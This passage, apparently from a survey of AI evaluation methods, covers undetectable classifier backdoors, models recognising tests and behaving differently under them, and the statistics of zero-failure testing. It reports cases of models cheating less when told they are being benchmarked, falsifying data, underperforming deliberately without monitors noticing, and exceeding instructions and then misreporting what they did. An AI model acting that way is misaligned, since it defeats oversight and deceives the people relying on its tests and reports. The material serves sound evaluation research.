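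One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a key can produce. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it works normally. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so the bank's accuracy tests would give the same results for both. The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that nobody can forge the signatures.

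Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple ways of training a classifier. A developer who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can produce a model that no efficient program can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even with the training data and a complete description of the model. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

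These results show what a dishonest developer could do to a classifier. They don't show that backdoors arise by accident, or that the stronger result holds for large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. The bank could demand proof that the company trained the classifier correctly, including how it chose the random numbers. The bank could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if it knows roughly how large a change triggers the backdoor.

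### Whether models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and had nine leading models judge which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

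*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The choice of transcripts affects these scores. All the models compared were more likely to judge a conversation to be real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and this kind of bias can change the models' ranking.

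Asking a model whether it is being tested gives a rough upper limit on how often it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Counting how often its written reasoning mentions being tested gives something closer to a lower limit, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%.

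In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to run the tests.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can note that it is probably being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. OpenAI therefore counts metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight, separately from oversight gaming, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI has another model look for both in the tested model's written reasoning, and acknowledges that this can't show what caused the behaviour.

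In a controlled experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that offered a chance to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line might also have worked simply as a reminder to behave. Even so, an evaluator who included the line would have reported a cheating rate of 7% for a model that cheated nearly five times as often without it.

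cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that readings from the model's internals linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

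Recognising a test could make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed they were, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But in past security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions. The institute is still investigating.

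### What a model can do and what it would do

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that these problems affect some tests much more than others. He distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try.

Hubinger trusts behaviour more as evidence of capability because the tester can train the model on the task first. Suppose a model hides its knowledge of biological weapons. The tester can train it on half of a set of questions about these weapons, then test it on the other half. The training should stop the model hiding what it knows, unless it can control how training changes it (gradient hacking), which Hubinger thinks is very hard. For some tasks, the tester can recognise a good answer but can't write one to train on, so she can only reward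 good attempts. Hubinger trusts this method less because a model could avoid the training by never making a good attempt (exploration hacking).

This approach doesn't work for alignment. If a tester trains a model to behave well and it then does, she hasn't learned how it would have behaved without that training. She has to observe the model as it is, and a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. Capability tests have the same weakness without the training step. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform when told to, without its monitors noticing.

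Testers can make tests more realistic so that fewer fall in the set $T$, but Hubinger expects this to fail against a sufficiently cautious model. Such a model could assume that everything is a test until it sees a sign that the tester can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for the tester to factor. It wouldn't need to be good at telling tests from real use, so imperfect AUROC scores are only limited reassurance.

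Evaluators can also build tests from real usage. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and kept each conversation up to the last turn. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's endings received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the tests Astra openly recognised.

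The replays were imperfect copies of real use. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% for the various models in the original conversations. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real record from a pair containing one of Astra's replays, it picked the replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Auditing the assistant's live decisions avoids this problem because real requests contain no signs of a test.

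Hubinger prefers evaluations based on understanding a model's internals, though he wrote that nobody yet knew how to measure such understanding reliably. Researchers have since made progress on the narrower problem of detecting when a model recognises a test. Li and colleagues cite work that detected this recognition in the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, and other studies in which changing such activity altered safety-related behaviour. An evaluator could run the same test with this activity intact and then suppressed. If the behaviour changed, recognition was probably affecting the score. If it didn't, the score would be more credible, although the model might also represent the test in some way the evaluator hadn't found. Outside evaluators usually can't do this with commercial models because they have no access to the internals. Even full access would not expose a deliberate backdoor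 in the two simple kinds of classifier that Goldwasser and colleagues studied.

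## What it means when a test finds no failures

Suppose all 20 of the refund assistant's mistakes were refusals of honest customers, so it paid no fraudulent claim in 1,000 tests. One fraudulent payout would have proved that someone can cheat the assistant. Finding none is evidence that nobody can, though, as Dijkstra's remark about bugs implies, it isn't proof. The retailer can often calculate how strong that evidence is.

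### Lower and upper limits on ability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) applies this asymmetry to dangerous capabilities such as hacking. If a model finds a security flaw in a test, that result sets a lower limit on its ability. The paper argues that no test sets an upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a test has shown all that a model can do. More training, better tools or a new way of prompting could let the model succeed at tasks it failed in the test.

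On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of security flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, software that organises a model's work and gives it tools. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating the original 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of 20.

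A success sets a lower limit on a model's ability only if the model really did the task, and some models have passed tests by reproducing a published fix from their training data or finding the answer in a file. Barnett and Thiergart also say it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. Repeating the success on new tasks removes much of this doubt.

Whether an upper limit is possible depends on what the evaluator wants to limit. Barnett and Thiergart consider the most a model could do with any prompt, tools and further training. The retailer wants to know how often one finished system, with a fixed prompt and fixed tools, will fail on requests from a known source. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score predicts performance on other items from the same set, and such a prediction can include an upper limit on the failure rate.

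Barnett and Thiergart treat misuse by people as an easier case than a model acting on its own, as they do in their proposal for declared assumptions. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. If evaluators still can't get the model to do something dangerous, attackers probably can't either. This reasoning fails if attackers obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Barnett and Thiergart also think current evaluations fall well short of the standard.

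Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. For failure rates, at least, evaluators can quantify the strength of the evidence.

### The rule of three

If each request independently has a chance $p$ of leading to a fraudulent payout, the chance of seeing none in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising a clean result becomes. By the usual convention, a clean result rules out any $p$ that would have given it less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest rate that remains is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

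$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. It approximates the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for a test with no failures.

For the retailer's 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3%. In a month with 50,000 requests, the assistant could therefore make up to about 150 fraudulent payouts, though the true number could be zero. The limit assumes that the tested requests are independent, and it would be higher if many of them concerned the same few shipments.

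The limit is so high partly because most of the tests could not have exposed the failure. If 2% of requests are fraudulent, the test contained only about 20 of them, and an assistant that refused all 20 could still be paying up to 14% of fraudulent claims. The retailer would learn much more by testing the assistant on 1,000 fraudulent claims. If it refused them all, it could be paying at most 0.3% of such claims. With about 1,000 fraudulent claims a month, the limit would be three payouts a month instead of 150.

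*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends this approach, called accelerated testing, because random tests may rarely include the conditions that account for most of the risk. Testers can run more tasks, feed in corrupted or hostile inputs, or worsen the system's environment, for example by breaking its tools. The retailer would still need the linking assumption that next month's frauds will resemble the ones it collected.

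### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur asks how much a test that finds no failures should change an evaluator's mind. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but anyone can check the results because they follow from a few short formulas.

The false-certification probability, $(1-p)^n$, is the chance that a system with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ tests without a failure. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. It would still have a 12% chance of passing the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts. If the model failed on one prompt in 100, its chance of passing AdvBench would be only 0.5%.

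Kaur then compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is $p$ and that it is half of that. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

To update, the evaluator multiplies the odds of the higher rate by this ratio. For AdvBench and a suspected rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who gave the higher rate a 50% probability before the test would give it about 44% afterwards, so the test changes the estimate little. For a suspected rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability falls from 50% to about 7%.

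Kaur uses this formula to work out how many tests an evaluator needs, all of them without a failure:

| What the evaluator wants | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A false-certification probability below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| To divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
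| To divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it should require the number of tests in the last row. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the practical maximum, and every figure for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would exceed that. For such rare failures, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

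The number of clean tests needed to shift the odds depends on the alternative being considered. Kaur compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate, and it takes 1,386 clean tests to halve the odds. If the alternative were a system that never fails, 693 would be enough. Kaur's comparison suits a developer who claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers.

### When one failure outweighs a clean test

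By the same comparison, a single failure would be stronger evidence than a clean result if the suspected rate is below about $0.69/n$, where $n$ is the number of test items. For AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, that threshold is about 1 in 750. If the suspected rate is 1 in 10,000, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

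Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence. Kaur calculates that at 1 in 100 it provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 should fail about five times in 520 prompts. A single failure divides the odds of the higher rate by about 7, and a clean result divides them by about 14.

These comparisons are about how often a model fails. One reproduced example is close to conclusive evidence that a model can produce a particular harmful answer at all, but a test that finds no examples is very weak evidence that it can't. People who disagree about the value of a test that finds no failures may be asking different questions.

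### Why a whole attack counts as one trial

The sample sizes in the table apply only to independent tests. When an expert attacker tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last reply, the prompts are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different attacker, or a different random starting point for an automated attack, with nothing carried over from the first. Counting the 100 prompts separately would make an unsuccessful attack look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

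One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur imagines a campaign with a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. For a suspected failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no model failures to lower the odds as much. But a high attack success rate is not enough to make a campaign informative. If this one also had an 85% chance of success against acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

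To estimate the 90%, evaluators can run the campaign on a model they know to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how reassuring a team of experts' failure to break a model is. The figure would also help evaluators judge whether they tried hard enough, which is the problem Barnett and Thiergart raise. It would be less useful for a model that hides its abilities, because the known model may be much easier to expose.

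### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers met this limit decades ago, when they began to use software to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so a tester would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see one. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

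They also estimated that fixing bugs during testing would take too long. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once they had removed 23 bugs, but the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

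Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. The refund assistant is closer to such a system than to a flight controller, because the retailer can run old requests through it much faster than customers send new ones. But somebody also has to check the answers, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes longer than running the system. The retailer could run millions of tests for failures that a program can recognise, such as a refund larger than the price paid, but not for failures that staff have to judge.

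Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at the problem from the point of view of someone deciding whether to trust a system. The requirement behind their work limited critical systems on passenger aircraft to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

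They asked how likely a system is to run for another $t$ hours if it has already run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the answer is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and an observer who wants even odds that it will work for another billion hours must first watch it work for a billion.

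If we count requests instead of hours, the refund assistant has an even chance of handling its next 1,000 requests, about 14 hours' worth, without a fraudulent payout. Its chance of handling a month's 50,000 requests without one is 1,000/51,000, or 2%. The formula in effect treats all failure rates as equally plausible before the test, so a retailer with good evidence from elsewhere that the failure rate is low could be more optimistic.

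For very high reliability, however, nearly all the confidence must come from the other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who expects a million hours of failure-free operation after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less expected that before the test began. A good record at the company that built the system gives only limited support. If its previous ten products all met the standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%.

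### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. By 2016, Google's whole fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

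Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But a real fleet will have some accidents, and measuring its accident rate takes much longer than showing that the rate is below a limit. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need 400 years to drive.

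In December 2025, engineers on a mailing list argued about these figures. One message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars each driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover the 275 million miles in about five months. This is a fair criticism of the time estimates, but a fleet that size is closer to a commercial launch than a test, so the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

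Strigini (2025), one of the two researchers behind the 1993 work on trust, defended the RAND argument in the same discussion. He described it as straightforward statistics for a car whose design and use don't change. AI developers seldom meet that condition, because they often replace their models. A retailer that switches to a new model after 50,000 decisions without a failure can't simply count those decisions as evidence about the new model, which may fail on different inputs.

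### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

These limits apply to tests that record only whether each output was a failure. Kaur points out that a scoring rule that also counts borderline cases makes failures more common, so fewer tests are needed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) go further in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and measure how close each test input comes to causing a failure.

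An input's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows a specified behaviour. If a retailer sends the same request to its assistant 1,000 times and the assistant pays three times, the elicitation probability of a payout is about 0.3%. A single run of that request would probably have looked safe.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, then try to predict how high these probabilities will go among inputs nobody has tested. They convert each probability $p$ to a score,

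$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which is higher for riskier inputs. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one input in $n$ exceeds. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest scores often follow a simple pattern in which

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest scores from the test, fit a straight line to them and extend it to larger values of $n$.

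Suppose the retailer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 requests. To keep the example simple, it fits the line to two points.

| Share of requests with at least this risk | Chance of a fraudulent payout |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Between the measured rows, the chance rises from 1 in 10^6 to 1 in 10^4, so the exponent falls by one third. If the line stays straight, the exponent falls by another third with each further row, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest request in a month of 50,000 would then have about a 1% chance of causing a payout, even though no tested request had a measured chance above 1 in 10,000.

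Small risks can also add up, such as over repeated attacks. If each of 100,000 requests had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a payout, the chance of at least one payout would be 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They had a language model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances and calculated the chance that each of four Claude models would give a specific harmful answer to each prompt. They then used small samples of the prompts to forecast the highest chance in much larger samples.

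Forecasts from 900 prompts of the result for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

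Across all sizes, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. Forecasting one in a billion when the true probability is one in a million may make little difference to one conversation, but it matters a great deal to a service that handles billions of them.

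The exact-answer measure also misses answers that give the same dangerous information in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. The average error was much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Sampling that many answers is expensive, but Jones and colleagues suggest that evaluators could save money by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest.

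All of this assumes that the test inputs and the later inputs come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say they did not study attackers who adapt. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have cost too much.

The line can be extended only if the worst untested inputs are more extreme versions of the worst tested ones. The fraudster's wording from the previous section, which makes the assistant pay any sum, might not be. If it triggers a separate fault, ordinary requests could show only low elicitation probabilities until someone finds that wording. The method is more promising for failures that differ from ordinary behaviour only in degree, such as an assistant being slightly too willing to believe a sad story.

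### Failures that were enough for a decision

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA attributed the decision to safety concerns researchers raised during internal testing (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and misreport what it had done, according to IANS (*OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

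OpenAI could decide to stop the release without knowing how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the tests had shown that it could misbehave and the company judged this serious enough. A single failure would not always justify withholding a model, since every model makes some mistakes and a model might misbehave only in situations that look like tests. But an unnecessary delay does much less harm than releasing a model that acts without permission and misreports what it did. If the same tests had found no failures, OpenAI would have needed to know how many independent tests it had run, how likely they were to expose the problem, and how closely they resembled real use before treating the result as a reason to release the model.

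## Predicting the score and predicting the single output

A failure rate, or an upper limit on one, gives the retailer an idea of how many mistakes to expect, but not of which requests the assistant will get wrong. The fifth step of the retailer's argument, that the assistant's outputs are predictable, could mean either that people can predict its average accuracy over many requests or that they can predict its output for a single request.

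It can be possible to predict the score accurately without being able to predict any single output, as with coin tosses. Suppose each new request has an independent 2% chance of making the assistant fail. In 95% of months with 50,000 requests, it will make between about 940 and 1,060 mistakes, so the retailer can hire the right number of people to handle complaints. But if nothing distinguishes the failing requests from the rest, the retailer's staff would have to check all 50,000 decisions to find the 1,000 or so mistakes.

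Predicting a single case can mean predicting whether the output will be right or predicting the output itself. A person can be confident that a calculator will get a long multiplication right without knowing the answer. A customer who has dealt with the assistant before may be sure that it will refuse her request without knowing whether it should. Most research is about predicting whether the output will be right.

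How well anyone can predict the assistant's success depends on whether its mistakes are random, like agent B's, or always fall on the same inputs, like agent A's. Let $s(x)$ be its chance of getting request $x$ right. If $s(x)$ is 0.98 for every request, no amount of data would help anyone predict the mistakes. If $s(x)$ is 0 for 2% of requests and 1 for the rest, every mistake is predictable in principle, though perhaps not in practice, as in the hash function example.

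Researchers estimate $s(x)$ by running the model on the same input several times. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) samples five answers to each mathematics problem and uses the share that are correct as the estimate. The estimate applies only to the wording tested, since a model can have a different chance of solving the same problem in another language.

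### Learning from test records

Besides a score, the test gives the retailer a list of 1,000 requests, each marked right or wrong. The retailer can use this list to train a second program, which researchers call an assessor, to estimate the chance of success on a new request. Researchers describe each input by a set of features, train the assessor to connect those features with success or failure, and check its forecasts on items it was not trained on. The retailer's list contains only 20 failures, which is very little to learn from, so the retailer would probably have to test the assistant on many more requests first.

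The simplest features come from the text of the input, such as which words it contains. An embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning, captures more. Features can also come from inside the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) recorded a model's internal activity after it read a mathematics or programming problem but before it wrote anything. A weighted sum of those readings could predict whether the model would solve the problem.

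Evaluators can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could do than for tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at estimating their success, except within the Claude family.

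In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models a series of contracts that paid \$1 for solving a task and cost \$1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that a model would succeed on half of them and earn nothing on average by accepting every contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned down more contracts after failing a few, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices made sense given their estimates, so the losses came from overconfidence, not poor decisions. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in these two experiments they had to answer without reasoning first, so current models may do better.

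### Calibration and discrimination

Good forecasts of success have two separate qualities. They are calibrated if they match how often the assistant succeeds, so that it is right on 90% of the requests with a 90% forecast. They discriminate if they are higher for successes than for failures. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half.

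The assistant's 20 test mistakes, as broken down earlier, were 3 on 600 late parcels, 6 on 300 wrong sizes and 11 on 100 broken goods. Three imaginary assessors might have made these forecasts:

| Forecast that the assistant will be right | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 98% for every request | yes | 0.5 |
| 99.5% for late parcels, 98% for wrong sizes, 89% for broken goods | yes | 0.80 |
| 60% for each request it gets right, 50% for each it gets wrong | no | 1 |

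The first assessor is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish correct outputs from mistakes because it only repeats the benchmark score. The third would be useless for planning because it predicts 598 successes instead of 980, but it identifies every mistake.

The second is the most realistic of the three. If staff handled all requests about broken goods, they would take on a tenth of the work, and the assistant would make 9 mistakes on the other 900 requests. Its error rate would fall from 2% to 1%, and its monthly mistakes from 1,000 to 450. But the assistant would have correctly decided 89 of every 100 requests sent to staff. The customer with the cracked kettle still can't know whether the assistant would get her request wrong, only that the risk is higher than usual.

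*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that language models' probability estimates for individual cases were usually poorly calibrated, but that in many tasks the models were more accurate when their estimates were closer to 0 or 1. In those tasks, an organisation could use the estimates to decide which cases to pass to a person, without treating them as accurate probabilities.

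### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors. They collected 41 language models' results on each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with 11,383 questions in their version. They represented each question in four ways, from short word sequences to OpenAI's embeddings, and trained three standard types of classifier on each representation. This gave 12 assessors per model, or 492 model-assessor pairs. None of the assessors took the model's answer as input.

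One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result. If $a(x_i)$ is the forecast for item $i$ and $v_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(x_i) - v_i\right)^2.$$

A perfect score is zero. The score rewards both calibration and discrimination, but it can be hard to interpret when failures are rare. In the table above, the constant forecast of 98% gets 0.0196, and the forecast by kind of request gets only slightly better, 0.0187, although it is much more useful.

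A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so Pacchiardi and colleagues rank each pair of model and assessor by what share of the questions the model could safely answer. The assessor rejects the questions the model seems most likely to get wrong until the error rate on the rest falls below a chosen limit, and the questions that remain count towards the score. A mediocre model with a good assessor can therefore score higher than a better model whose mistakes are hard to predict.

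Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs had an AUROC close to chance, and only a few came near 0.7. The most accurate model got 75% of the questions right. At an error tolerance of 20%, the best pairs could keep many of the questions, but the share dropped sharply at 10% and was near zero for every pair below 5%. The assessors did even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which was not in their training data.

In the largest errors of the best pair, the questions that the model failed when the assessor was confident it would succeed were short, and many looked straightforward. The questions that the model got right when the assessor expected failure were very long, and many were about law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and the model was at fault. The assessor may also have relied too much on length and subject.

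### Rating what a task demands

Features based on words may not carry over to tasks with a different vocabulary. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to describe questions in a way that applies to any task. Their method, ADeLe, rates what a question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 could meet a demand of level 2 and one in 1,000 a demand of level 4.

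GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and it agreed well with the human consensus on a sample of 900 ratings. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, meaning the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. One small reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K, where a typical problem has demands of 2 and 1 on those scales, but only 13.3% of the hard version of OlymMATH, where the demands are often 4 or 5. Although both benchmarks test mathematical reasoning, a score on one would have been a poor guide to the score on the other.

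To predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, they trained an assessor for each model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested each assessor on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of the training data, and finally on whole benchmarks left out. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models.

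| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| full text, read by a language model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| average of simple word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| the model's overall accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratings are no better than the full text on familiar tasks, but they are better on unfamiliar ones, where the assessor based on word embeddings does no better than chance. The forecasts based on ratings also stayed fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

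Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and was not measured on new tasks.

Suppose the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. If the retailer's staff took the riskiest 10% of requests, they would catch about half of the assistant's mistakes at an AUROC of 0.84 and a little over a third at 0.75. If they took 10% of requests at random, they would catch a tenth of the mistakes.

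The retailer should probably expect less than this. ADeLe's questions range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and predicting that a model will do worse on the olympiad problems is easier than predicting which of them it will fail. Refund requests are all one kind of task, so predicting failures among them is more like PredictaBoard's test within a single benchmark, where most assessors were close to chance.

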